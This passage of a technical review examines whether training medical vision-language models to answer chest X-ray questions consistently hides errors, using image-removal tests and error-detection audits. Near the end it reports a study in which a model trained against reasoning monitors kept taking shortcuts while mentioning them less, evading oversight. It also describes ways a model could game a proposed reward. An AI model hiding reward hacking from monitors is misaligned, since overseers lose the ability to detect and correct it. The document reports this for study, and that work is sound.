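### How much one training run can show

The study covers one model and only yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Larger general-purpose models still change some of their answers when a question is reworded. In August 2026, SAIL Lab tested several on the 500 hardest questions from each of three X-ray collections. Rewording changed the answer in 5.7% of pairs for Kimi K3, 8.4% for Claude Opus 5 with thinking switched off and 9.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The MedGemma results don't show whether the same training would make these models more accurate or only more consistent.

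Other adapters for MedGemma-4B give mixed results. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested two on larger sets of questions in PSF-Med. In *Predictive Entropy as a Joint Screen for Error and Paraphrase Instability* (2026), they used 2,000 training examples and a loss that again combined consistency and accuracy. The table shows percent accuracy before and after training.

| Study | Layers trained | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
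|---|---|---|---|
| PSF-Med | 15 to 19 | 88.3 → 89.9 | 59.0 → 82.1 |
| PSF-Med | All 34 | 88.3 → 84.3 | 59.0 → 40.0 |
| Predictive Entropy | 15 to 19 | 84.7 → 80.6 | 78.7 → 91.4 |
| Predictive Entropy | All 34 | 84.7 → 84.2 | 78.7 → 66.2 |

In PSF-Med, the adapter on all 34 layers reduced the share of PadChest rephrasings that changed the answer, from 13.1% to 10.3%, but accuracy fell by 19 points. The adapters on layers 15 to 19 did far better on PadChest. However, unlike the one in the training study, these question sets were not balanced, so a change in how often a model answers "yes" could explain part of the gains and losses.

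Random variation between training runs matters even more. For the Predictive Entropy study, Sadanandan and Behzadan trained five adapters on layers 15 to 19 that differed only in their random starting point. Accuracy ranged from 77.6% to 87.2% on MIMIC-CXR and from 52% to 92% on PadChest, so the 91.4% in the table is close to the best of the five. If accuracy varies even roughly as much in the 500-pair training, its changes of two or three points are almost no evidence of the method's effect.

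The training also needs labels, and a model can answer a labelled test question correctly without relying on the X-ray. Sadanandan and Behzadan removed the image and found that related adapters often gave the same answer.

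## Chest X-ray models with the image removed, and the errors the check still catches

A model may give the same answer to every wording of a question because it reads the X-ray reliably, or because it hardly uses the X-ray at all. Removing the image is one way to tell the difference. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan did this with five models: MedGemma-4B, two adapted versions of it, LLaVA-Rad (a VLM built for radiology), and an adapted version of LLaVA-Rad. They had trained all three adapters to make the models less sensitive to wording. The "targeted" MedGemma adapter covers layers 15 to 19, and the "full" one covers all 34.

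They put each question to a model in its original wording and in five others, then asked the original question again with no image. The reply to this last question is the text-only answer. Comparing the answers sorts the questions into four categories:

| | Text-only answer differs | Text-only answer is the same |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer to every wording | Ideal | Dangerous |
| Different answer to at least one wording | Fragile | Worst |

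Every answer in the first row passes a consistency check, so a model can have a flip rate of zero even if all its answers are Dangerous.

### Fewer flips and more answers that ignore the image

The questions came from MIMIC-CXR (98 questions, about half with "yes" as the right answer) and PadChest (861 questions, 81% "yes"). For LLaVA-Rad, the sets had 78 and 732 questions. The table gives percentages.

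| Model | MIMIC-CXR, flip rate | MIMIC-CXR, Dangerous | PadChest, flip rate | PadChest, Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 42.9 | 25.5 | 81.7 | 9.1 |
| MedGemma, targeted | 20.4 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 53.8 |
| MedGemma, full | 4.1 | 78.6 | 23.8 | 60.7 |
| LLaVA-Rad | 30.8 | 65.4 | 1.5 | 98.5 |
| LLaVA-Rad, adapted | 21.8 | 56.4 | 25.4 | 44.7 |

Across these ten results, the flip rate and the Dangerous share have a correlation of −0.89. Part of this is because only consistent answers can be Dangerous, so a model that flips more has fewer answers that could be. A fairer comparison uses all the answers that stay the same without the image, consistent or not, and gives a correlation of −0.83, calculated from the published counts. But that correlation depends heavily on the PadChest results for the two unadapted models. Without them it is about −0.49, which is too weak to distinguish from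 zero with only eight results.

The MIMIC-CXR results for MedGemma are better evidence, because they compare versions of one model on the same balanced questions. The share of answers that stayed the same without the image rose from 55.1% in the original model to 65.3% with the targeted adapter and 80.6% with the full one. An answer that doesn't change is equally right or wrong with or without the image, so removing the image can lower accuracy by at most the share of answers that do change. That limit is 44.9 percentage points for the original model, 34.7 with the targeted adapter and 19.4 with the full one.

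LLaVA-Rad shows that consistency training need not have this effect. On MIMIC-CXR, its adapter lowered both the flip rate and the Dangerous share.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also asked whether a model's confidence could expose Dangerous answers. They measured it by entropy, which for a yes-or-no question is

H = −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the probability of "yes". Entropy is 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0.20 when *p* is 0.95. Across the PadChest results, Dangerous answers had lower average entropy than Fragile ones, so a system that passed only confident answers would tend to let them through. This is less of a separate warning than it seems. In their study of entropy, Sadanandan and Behzadan found that it predicted flips with an AUROC of about 0.82 for MedGemma and 0.83 for the adapted LLaVA-Rad. A confidence threshold therefore flags many of the same answers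 as rephrasing does, and is likely to miss many of the same errors.

### What a perfect model would score

Suppose a model answers every question about an X-ray correctly, however the question is worded, and answers "yes" whenever it has no image. On PadChest, "yes" is correct 81% of the time, so 81% of the model's answers would stay the same without the X-ray and count as Dangerous. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any model with more than 50% Dangerous answers, so this one would fail. If it answered "no" whenever it had no image, only 19% of its answers would be Dangerous and it would pass, although it would be just as accurate with the X-rays. On a set with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, 50% of its answers would be Dangerous either way.

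They acknowledge that the test gives only an upper limit on how much a model relies on text, and that the surplus of "yes" answers inflates the PadChest figures. They also reply that the effect appears whether the right answer is "yes" or "no". With the full adapter, 100% of the PadChest questions whose right answer was "no" were Dangerous, compared with 52% of those with the answer "yes". The perfect model that says "yes" without an image would show 0% for "no" and 100% for "yes", so a fixed "yes" does not explain their result.

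One remedy is to subtract the agreement that would occur by chance. If a model says "yes" to a share *y* of the questions with the image and *z* without it, the expected agreement is

C = *yz* + (1 − *y*)(1 − *z*)

and Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, is (A − C)/(1 − C), where A is the observed agreement. For the perfect model that says "yes" without an image, A and C are both 0.81, so kappa is zero. A model that answered at random would also have a kappa of about zero, so the measure is useful only alongside accuracy.

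In August, SAIL Lab (2026) published both for newer models. The table gives percentages for the 500 hardest PadChest questions, excluding those where the lab could not read the model's reply.

| Model | Right with X-ray | Right without | Same answer | Expected by chance | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6 | 62.6 | 74.2 | 70.3 | 69.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 77.4 | 68.5 | 87.0 | 82.3 | 84.3 |
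| GPT-5-mini | 80.4 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 5, thinking off | 72.0 | 82.2 | 81.8 | 69.3 | 75.6 |

All four models would fail the 50% test, but GPT-5.6 Sol clearly should not. It answered 127 questions correctly only when it had the X-ray, and two correctly only when it didn't. Without an image, it answered "no" to 97% of the questions, and "no" was often right. Claude Opus 5 has a similar Dangerous share, but it was less accurate with the X-ray than without it.

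On MIMIC-CXR, the Dangerous share separates these two models better. They were about equally consistent, giving the same answer to every wording of a question 82% and 81% of the time, but 30.2% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were Dangerous, compared with 63.5% of Claude's. Removing the X-ray lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy by 26 points and Claude's by only 2. Two models can therefore score about the same on a consistency check but differ greatly in how much they use the image.

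A changed answer is also imperfect evidence that a model used the image, since some answers change by chance. When SAIL Lab asked GPT-5-mini the same MIMIC-CXR questions again with the same X-rays, 7.5% of the answers changed.

Measuring how much accuracy a model loses when the image is altered avoids some of these problems. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Murali and colleagues, 2026) shows this with 400 medical questions. The researchers cut each image into patches and shuffled them. The original Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its answer 51.8% of the time, while CORAL, a version they had trained to depend more on images, kept its answer 69.8% of the time. By that measure, CORAL used the images less. But shuffling lowered CORAL's accuracy by 16.5 points and the original model's by 12.8, which suggests that CORAL used the images more, though the difference between the two losses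 could be chance.

The result also depends on how the tester removes the image. When Zafar and colleagues omitted it entirely, CORAL lost 12.5 points and the original model lost 22.0. A model may do badly without an image because the format is unfamiliar, and the drop would then overstate how much it normally gets from the image.

### PadChest answers that were better without the X-ray

The published PadChest figures have a stranger problem than the surplus of "yes" answers. Because each question has only two possible answers, yes or no, we can work out how often the model was right without the image. Its text-only answer was right if it matched a correct original answer or differed from a wrong one. We used this rule to calculate the last column, which Sadanandan and Behzadan do not publish, from the accuracy they report for each category.

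| Model | Right with X-ray | Right without, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 42.3% | 98.0% |
| MedGemma, targeted | 71.7% | 98.3% |
| MedGemma, full | 41.5% | 61.8% |
| LLaVA-Rad | 82.6% | 82.0% |
| LLaVA-Rad, adapted | 61.7% | 96.0% |

MedGemma did far worse with the X-ray than without it. Its answers with and without the image differed in 492 cases, and the answer given with the image was wrong in 486 of them. In one of the published examples, the targeted model correctly answered "yes" to "Is there infiltrates?" without the X-ray, but answered "no" when shown it.

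Sadanandan and Behzadan attribute the high accuracy of Dangerous answers to the fact that "yes" was the right answer to 81% of the questions. That can't fully explain the 98% accuracy, because always saying "yes" would be right only 81% of the time. The wording of the questions must also have given away many answers, unless the answer key was faulty. There is some evidence that the wording of PadChest questions does this. The 500 questions in SAIL Lab's later test use only 47 distinct wordings, and GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 5 got more than 82% of the questions right without an image. Always giving the more common answer would get only about 60% right.

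The models may also have received faulty versions of the X-rays. Sadanandan and Behzadan apparently used the same 861 questions in their entropy study, where the unadapted MedGemma was right 78.7% of the time rather than 42.3%. PadChest's original images are 16-bit files, and software that mishandles such files can turn them almost white. This would help explain why the X-rays did so much harm. In its August tests, SAIL Lab used an image-loading method that is safe for 16-bit files, but it does not say that the earlier study mishandled them.

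The four category names are misleading on this set. Across all the models, only 13 of the 455 Ideal answers were right, compared with 648 of the 753 Worst ones. Sadanandan and Behzadan recommend flagging any answer that stays the same without the image, however consistent it is. A user who did this and also flagged inconsistent answers would have kept only the Ideal ones, 97% of which were wrong. If a model had read every X-ray perfectly but given MedGemma's text-only answers when it had no image, 98% of its answers would have been classed as Dangerous.

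The PadChest set may also overstate how often MedGemma normally contradicts itself. Sadanandan and Behzadan call the set a "flip bank" but do not explain how they chose its questions. In PSF-Med, they use "FlipBank" for a separate set of 158 MIMIC-CXR cases, which they picked because MedGemma had changed its answer. If they chose the PadChest questions in a similar way, that would help explain why MedGemma's flip rate was 81.7% in the flip bank but 42.4% on a broader set of 3,812 PadChest questions.

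Selecting questions this way also exaggerates the benefit of training. A question may enter the set because the original model happened to be nearly undecided about it. Almost any change to the model could then make its answers more consistent, even one unrelated to wording. Sadanandan and Behzadan say they set aside a random 15% of the bank to calibrate the model's probabilities, so the later set of 732 questions for LLaVA-Rad does not add a second filter.

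Selection may not explain everything, because MedGemma's flip rate was also high on the 98 MIMIC-CXR questions, at 42.9%, compared with the 15.6% that Sadanandan and Behzadan report on a much larger MIMIC-CXR set. The smaller study used five rephrasings for every question. Some of them used negation, a kind of rephrasing that the PSF-Med judge later rejected most often, so some of the study's flips may be false contradictions.

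### How many errors inconsistency flagged

The same published figures show how well inconsistency alone detected errors on PadChest, though Sadanandan and Behzadan do not make this calculation. For the unadapted MedGemma, one of the 412 Fragile answers and 283 of the 291 Worst answers were right. A consistency check flags both categories, so it would flag 419 (411 + 8) of the 497 wrong answers and 284 (1 + 283) of the 364 right ones.

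| Model | Wrong answers | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong among passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma | 497 of 861 | 84% (419) | 78% (284) | 49% (78 of 158) |
| MedGemma, targeted | 244 of 861 | 92% (225) | 24% (150) | 4% (19 of 486) |
| MedGemma, full | 504 of 861 | 27% (136) | 19% (69) | 56% (368 of 656) |
| LLaVA-Rad | 127 of 732 | 1% (1) | 2% (10) | 17% (126 of 721) |
| LLaVA-Rad, adapted | 280 of 732 | 14% (38) | 33% (148) | 44% (242 of 546) |

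With the full adapter, the model made about as many errors as before, but the consistency check caught far fewer of them. A user who accepted every consistent answer would have accepted 78 wrong answers from the original model and 368 from this one. The drop in flip rate from 81.7% to 23.8% would have looked like a great improvement.

Even so, the check was already poor before the full adapter was trained. It flagged 82% of all answers, so flagging the same number at random would have caught about 82% of the errors, almost as many as the check did. After training, it flagged 24% of the answers and caught 27% of the errors, again only slightly better than chance. It missed fewer errors before training because it flagged so many more answers.

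The targeted adapter had the opposite effect. It halved the number of errors, and the check became much better at finding the rest. The check flagged 44% of the answers, including 92% of the wrong ones, and only 19 of the 486 answers that passed were wrong. Training can therefore make a consistency check more useful, at least on one set of questions.

The check failed in two other ways on LLaVA-Rad. The original model answered "yes" to 89.6% of the PadChest questions and almost never changed its answer, so the check caught one error in 127. The adapted model contradicted itself more often, but mostly on questions it had answered correctly. About 80% of its flagged answers were right, compared with 56% of those that passed.

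These totals do not show what happened to individual questions. The full adapter may have made some of the original errors consistent, or it may have corrected them and introduced new errors on other questions. The published accuracies by category also cover only PadChest, so we cannot repeat the calculation on the more balanced MIMIC-CXR questions.

### Possible reasons for the difference between adapters

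The targeted adapter may have improved the PadChest answers by making the model less responsive to the X-ray. Errors fell by 253, from 497 to 244, and the number of answers that changed when the image was removed fell by 249, from 492 to 243. The two drops are nearly equal because the text-only answers were right about 98% of the time, so giving the text-only answer more often on this set was almost the same as being right more often.

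A model that had learned to read the X-rays better would also move toward the right answers and show the same pattern, so the PadChest set cannot separate these explanations. The sharper check has the same weakness. If the model is stable when it gives its text-only answer and unstable when it gives a different one, inconsistency will be a very good sign of error on questions where the text-only answer is nearly always right, but it might not be on other questions.

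The MIMIC-CXR results suggest that the targeted model came to rely less on the image, though the full model's reliance fell further. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, a study that trained an adapter on the same layers, also gives reason for caution. It reports that accuracy rose by only three points on a balanced set of PadChest questions, compared with 29 points in the flip bank.

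It is also unclear whether the developers trained these adapters with correct answers. In *Consistent but Dangerous*, Sadanandan and Behzadan describe a loss that compares only the probabilities for two wordings. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, such a loss made the model answer "yes" to everything, so they added correct answers to the training. But the targeted adapters in the two studies have the same layers, rank and scaling.

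The adapters in *Consistent but Dangerous* had not collapsed in that way, since both MedGemma versions still flipped on some MIMIC-CXR questions. The training therefore seems more likely to have included correct answers that the description left out. But a run without labels could also have ended before the collapse was complete, so the published descriptions do not establish whether the training used labels.

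If the full adapter was trained only for agreement, the theory predicts its increase in hidden errors. If its training also included correct answers, labels from an American hospital did not prevent its errors from becoming more consistent on X-rays from a Spanish hospital.

Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest that an adapter on all 34 layers has more capacity to learn shortcuts from the text. The MedGemma results on MIMIC-CXR fit this explanation, but they tested only one adapter of each kind. Retraining the targeted adapter from different random starting points changed its PadChest accuracy by more than the gap between the two adapters on MIMIC-CXR.

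A larger test gave similar results, though it has its own problems. PSF-Med contains 92,856 rephrasings of 26,850 questions about X-rays from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested nine models on it and found that between 3.3% and 36.8% of rephrasings changed the answer, depending on the model. On the Vietnamese X-rays, MedGemma was right 57.2% of the time without an adapter, 74.7% with the targeted adapter and 53.5% with the full adapter. The three ranked in the same order on PadChest. Both adapters reduced the number of changed answers on all three collections.

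The answer key behind these accuracies may also have been faulty. SAIL Lab notes that its earlier scripts recorded "yes" as the right answer to every question, apparently when testing commercial models. With such a key, accuracy is the share of "yes" answers. PSF-Med gives GPT-5-mini an accuracy of 5.6% on hard PadChest questions, whereas the corrected August test gives 80.4% on a new selection. The lab does not say whether the same fault affected the MedGemma figures. In the August test, "yes" was also the recorded answer to all 500 of the hardest Vietnamese questions, so a model could score well on them without telling sick patients from healthy ones.

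### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

Replacing the X-ray with another patient's avoids the unfamiliar format of a question with no image. Sadanandan and Behzadan did this for all 4,497 combinations of model and question, using five randomly chosen replacements for each. Depending on the model and dataset, Dangerous answers stayed the same in 78% to 97% of swaps, and Ideal answers in 26% to 77%. With a black image instead, 97% to 100% of the Dangerous answers stayed the same.

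The swap test is better evidence than the black image test, which nearly repeats the original test. But a model should keep its answer if both patients have the finding or neither does. We can't tell what share of answers should have changed without knowing how often that happened.

*ModaLens* (2026) separates these cases in a test of medical VLMs. It used a conventional image classifier's estimate of whether the finding in question was present in each X-ray as a rough answer key. The models changed their answers 31.2% of the time when the classifier predicted that the right answer had changed, and 13.8% of the time when it predicted that the right answer was the same. The models were therefore using the image, but they missed most of the changes. Some of the apparent misses must be classifier errors. When the prompt also included a written radiology report, the two rates fell to 7.4% and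 3.6%.

Sadanandan and Behzadan also compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no" with and without the image. For LLaVA-Rad on PadChest, 98.5% of the answers were Dangerous, but the two sets of probabilities were nearly identical for only 0.5% of the questions. Removing the X-ray usually changed the model's confidence but not its answer. A user who saw only "yes" or "no" would have got the same answer without the image in 98.5% of cases, but this doesn't mean the model ignored the image in all of them.

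### Fewer flips with more use of the image

A model can use the image and still answer consistently. In PSF-Med, Sadanandan and Behzadan replaced the X-rays with blank images and measured flips again. On questions about whether a finding was present, MedGemma-4B's flip rate rose from about 18% to 44%, so the X-ray had been making its answers more stable. The larger MedGemma-27B's flip rate rose only from about 9% to 15%. It gave the same answer with a blank image as with the X-ray 85.0% of the time, compared with 66.4% for the smaller model, so its consistency depended more on the text. It was still slightly more accurate on questions with verified answers, at 74.8% compared with 71.2%.

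A further comparison used 200 PadChest X-rays on which radiologists had marked the abnormal area. The model gave strong attention to 8.4% of the marked area on questions where it flipped, compared with 14.2% on questions where it did not. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that attention is a rough guide to what a network uses, but the result still suggests that some flips happen because the model's attention is not focused on the relevant part of the image.

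The clearest counterexample involves no training. Sadanandan and Behzadan switched off feature 3818, the internal feature they had linked to how a question is phrased, whenever MedGemma-4B answered. The table shows the effect in percentages. "Same when blank" is the share of answers that stayed the same with a blank image, and "changed by swap" is the share that changed with another patient's X-ray.

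| Questions | Feature 3818 | Flip rate | Accuracy | Same when blank | Changed by swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | On | 15.6 | 78.2 | 66.4 | 30.8 |
| | Off | 10.8 | 76.9 | 63.1 | 32.4 |
| PadChest | On | 42.4 | 69.1 | 58.7 | 38.2 |
| | Off | 33.8 | 67.6 | 55.4 | 40.1 |

In both collections, the model contradicted itself less and depended more on the image. Switching off a different feature with similar average activity had almost no effect, so general disruption of the network does not explain the result. The trade-off between consistency and use of the image is therefore avoidable, although these changes are much smaller than those from the adapters.

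Accuracy fell by 1.3 and 1.5 points even though dependence on the image increased. A model can depend on the X-ray and still misread it. Sadanandan and Behzadan do not report which answers stopped flipping, so we cannot calculate whether the remaining flips were a better or worse guide to errors than before.

They also tried rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" before giving it to the model. This lowered the flip rate on MIMIC-CXR from 15.6% to 12.4%, with little effect on accuracy or use of the image. Such rewriting could be useful in a hospital, where two doctors who word the same question differently would get the same answer. But if the software turns both wordings into one sentence, comparing the answers only compares the model's reply with itself. Anyone using rephrasings to look for errors would have to bypass the rewriting step.

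## Checks that training has not used

A hospital that uses a model trained for consistency still needs a way to find the model's errors. The obvious candidate is a held-out check, one not used in training or in choosing between models. Developers can easily spoil such a check by accident. A developer who trains several adapters and keeps the one whose answers flip least often on the check's rephrasings has selected for agreement on that check, even if none of those rephrasings appeared in training.

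A check can also fail because it measures nearly the same thing as the reward. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, rewarding it for citations, legal jargon and length. They also logged a warning score for replies that merely look lawyerly, which they did not include in the reward. The average warning score rose from 0.84 to 0.98 out of 1, and nearly every reply scored close to the maximum, so the score no longer distinguished between replies. Accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mainly because most replies no longer contained a final "yes" or "no".

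Sahoo and Shenk blame the fact that both the score and the reward depended on length, and conclude that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the reward. They showed that training can distort a score even when the score is not part of the reward. But this score was a poor guide to correctness even before training, so they did not show that training made a reliable check unreliable.

### New wordings and new relations

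Wordings withheld from training have the same weakness, because the effect of training on rephrasings carries over to them, as Li and colleagues found with their robot policy. A tester who tries new wordings on such a model will probably find that its answers rarely change, even if many of them are wrong.

A check is further from the training if it uses a kind of relation between questions that was withheld from training. For example, a developer could train on rephrasings and keep entailed questions for checking. Goel and colleagues' training on follow-up questions did little to make answers consistent across rephrasings, so training on one relation seems to leave many contradictions on another.

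Nobody seems to have measured how well such a check finds errors after training. The remaining contradictions might occur mostly on wrong answers or mostly on right ones. Entailed questions also miss any error that affects the model's whole reading of the image.

### Changing what the image shows

Suppose a photograph shows three birds and someone paints one out. The right count must fall by one, so a model that answers "three" both times has made at least one mistake. This proves an error without an answer key, as contradictory answers to two wordings of a question do, but here the model fails by giving the same answer. A model that had learned to answer "yes" to everything would fail whenever an edit reverses the right answer to a yes-or-no question.

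Removing the image proves less, because a question about a missing image has no right answer to compare with the model's. If the model repeats its answer when shown another patient's X-ray, that proves an error only if the checker knows that the right answers differ.

In Sun and colleagues' tests with visual illusions, GPT-5 was usually right about the originals but rarely about versions altered to make the usual answer wrong. If each illusion had one altered version, their figures imply that for at least 87% of the illusions, GPT-5 kept at least one answer that should have changed. A checker could catch these errors knowing only that the edit reversed the right answers.

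In all these cases, though, GPT-5 answered correctly about the original drawing. For a user who asked only about the original, the check would have flagged a correct answer. Such edits test whether a model reads the image, so they are better for judging a model than for judging a single answer.

Insensitivity to the image carries some information about errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) measured how strongly models responded when regions of an image were blurred. In the three pairs of models it examined in detail, the two models were most often both wrong on questions where neither responded much to the blurring.

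The main difficulty is making edits that certainly change the correct answer. Painting a bird out of a photo is easy, but removing fluid from a chest X-ray takes specialized software and a radiologist to confirm the result. Such edits would be especially useful for testing models like Chou and colleagues', which learn to keep their answer when a picture is restyled or partly covered. These models might also learn to keep their answer when an edit changes the correct one, but Chou and colleagues did not test this.

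### Rewarding agreement only when the image matters

Sadanandan and Behzadan suggest building the image test into training, with a loss that rewards consistency only where the model's answer differs from the one it gives without the image. They argue that this would prevent Dangerous answers, which are consistent but stay the same when the image is removed. They leave the design and testing of the loss to others.

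The simplest version would often favor wrong answers. Suppose a model answers "yes" to "Is it winter?" without seeing an image. When it is shown a snowy street, it gets no reward for answering "yes" to both wordings of the question, because that matches its answer without the image, but it gets the full reward for answering "no" to both. In reinforcement learning that compares several attempts, the right answer would score below average and become less likely.

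Many right answers match what a model would say without the image, including half of a perfect model's answers on a balanced set of questions. In the more extreme case of MedGemma's targeted adapter on PadChest, the loss would reward 23 consistent answers, only six of which were right, and would not reward another 463, of which 461 were right. These questions are unusual because the model did better on them without the X-rays, but they show how badly the rule could misdirect training.

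The reward would also vary across diseases. With the same adapter, 80.4% of the answers about an enlarged heart were Dangerous, compared with none of those about infiltrates (hazy areas in the lungs). Training would therefore do little to stabilize answers about some of the most common findings.

A model could also earn this reward without learning to read images. If the answers without an image come from the original model and stay fixed, the trained model can learn to give the opposite answer every time. If they come from the model being trained, it can learn to say "no" without an image and "yes" with one, whatever the image shows. Both models would have a flip rate of zero and no Dangerous answers by the measure used in training. On a balanced set of questions, the second model would be right half the time.

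Adding a larger reward for correct answers would prevent this on labelled questions, but the image-removal test would still be a training target. The tester would then need a different test, such as swapping or editing the image. The model that says "yes" to every image would fail those tests because its answer never changes.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a similar effect in models that write out their reasoning. In a small training run unrelated to any released model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Shortcut-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

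A monitor that searched the reasoning for such mentions could have caught up to 88.8% of the shortcuts at the start of training, but only up to 63.6% at the end. In a comparable run that kept the reasoning out of view, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Google avoids training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

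### Asking a different model

Training one model to answer consistently does not change another, so the second model's answers can be used to check the first's. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) applies this to language models by measuring how low a probability a second model assigns to the first one's answer. It argues that a signal taken only from the first model is limited, because that model can be confident in a wrong answer.

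Several VLMs together can also locate errors within a longer reply. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* describes a 2026 entry in a competition to mark false passages in VLM outputs. The entry used several VLMs trained as separate annotators, combined their markings by majority vote, and came first in three of four languages.

How much a second model helps depends on how often the two make the same mistakes. Bugaud (2026), in *Hidden Clones*, tested 17 VLMs from eight families on everyday photographs. Across questions, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. To see what this means for a check, suppose two models each get 20% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and a checker flags every disagreement. If *e* is each model's error rate and φ the correlation between their errors, both are wrong with probability

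*e*² + φ*e*(1 − *e*)

The table applies this formula to Bugaud's correlations, with zero for comparison.

| Correlation | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Wrong among passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 20% | 6% |
| 0.53 | 38% | 9% | 15% |
| 0.67 | 26% | 7% | 16% |

Where more than two answers are possible, two wrong models may disagree, which improves detection, but they often choose the same wrong answer. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues, 2026) compared three VLMs on 1,500 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases, compared with 26% to 27% when the researchers shuffled the questions. If two wrong answers match 70% of the time, the detection rate in the second row of the table rises from 38% to about 56%.

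Adding more models does not remove the problem. Bugaud estimates that 17 models carry about as much information as 2.5 to 3.6 independent ones. His published counts allow a rough calculation for the best model on the photograph questions, if an answer counts as right when it got any credit. Flagging the model's answer whenever any other model disagreed would catch at least 87% of its errors, but would also flag at least 55% of its right answers. Flagging it only when it differed from the weighted majority vote would raise few false alarms, about 3%, but might catch as few as a quarter of the errors.

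Making the second model more accurate can make it a worse check. *SpecLook* (2026) compared two models on 6,294 questions, giving the second model either its own view of the image or the first model's view. Sharing the view lowered the second model's error rate from 18.7% to 15.5%, but raised the correlation between the two models' errors from 0.43 to 0.54. The share of questions that both models got wrong rose by 0.41 percentage points, so the second model would have missed more of the first one's errors.

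Different models' errors may overlap more as the models improve. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), pairs of more accurate language models agreed more often when both were wrong, as did pairs from the same developer. The model used as a check should therefore come from a different family and should not have supplied any of the training answers. For example, GPT-4.1 would be a poor check on Jing and colleagues' models, which were trained on its answers and may have learned its mistakes.

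### A labelled audit

None of these checks comes with a known detection rate for a newly trained model. The direct way to find out is to label some answers:

1. Collect images and questions from ordinary use, leaving out any that helped to train the model or to choose between versions.
2. Draw a random sample of the questions, whether or not the check flags the answers, and have people answer them without seeing the models' answers.
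3. Run the check on the model from before training and the one from after it, and compare their detection rates, false-alarm rates and shares of wrong answers among those that pass.

The random sample matters because labelling only flagged answers would show how often a flag is justified, but not how many errors the check misses.

The number of errors in the sample limits how precisely the audit can measure the detection rate. For a detection rate *D* measured on *n* errors, the 95% margin is approximately

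1.96 × √(*D*(1 − *D*)/*n*)

A detection rate of 84% measured on 100 errors has a margin of error of about 7 points either way. If the model gets 10% of questions wrong, finding 100 errors takes about 1,000 labelled answers. The 900 right answers in that sample are enough to measure a false-alarm rate of 10% to within about 2 points. In Sahoo and Shenk's study, the trained model gave a clear answer to only about 35 questions, so the 95% interval around its 65.7% accuracy on them is wide, from 49% to 79%.

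Comparing two models requires more labels than measuring one. A sample of 100 errors from each model is enough to show a fall in the detection rate from 84% to 27%, like the one MedGemma's full adapter showed on PadChest, but not a fall from 84% to 74%, because the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 500 errors from each model, or roughly 5,000 labelled questions at a 10% error rate. If training has halved the error rate, measuring the new model with the same precision takes twice as many labels.

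A hospital that only wants to know how often unflagged answers are wrong needs fewer labeled answers. If it labels a random sample of 400 unflagged answers and finds 4% wrong, the margin of error is about 2 percentage points.

Mistakes in the labels can matter more than the size of the sample. Suppose 2% of the labels on 1,000 yes-or-no questions are wrong, the model makes 100 errors, and the check has a true detection rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The faulty labels make 18 right answers look wrong and two wrong answers look right. As a result, 116 answers count as errors, and the measured detection rate falls to about 73%. A second expert would remove most of this distortion by reviewing only the 116 answers that disagree with their labels.

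Faulty labels may also be found among questions where all the models choose the same option and the answer key gives a different one. Degtiarev and colleagues found 134 such questions among their 1,500, counting only the answers they could read. The key is probably wrong on some of these, but models often share errors, so only a person can tell which.

Where people cannot label the images reliably, rendered scenes can be used instead. The software draws each scene from a list of objects that records how many birds there are and where each one is. From this list, it can produce the question, the right answer, the entailed questions and an exact edit that changes the answer, for thousands of scenes with little effort. Images from a generative model are less dependable because they may not match the prompt, as happened with some of Kaya and colleagues' practice images.

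Rendered scenes leave out poor lighting, unusual objects, variation in a disease between patients, and the questions that users really ask. A model may make different errors on real images, and it may repeat more of those errors under every rewording, so a detection rate from rendered scenes could be too high or too low for the hospital. A few real cases with reliable labels, such as X-rays for which a later scan settled the diagnosis, would reveal a large gap between the detection rates on rendered and real images. If the check caught 84% of errors on rendered scenes but only about half of 35 errors on real images, the 95% interval for the real detection rate would run from about 34% to 66%.
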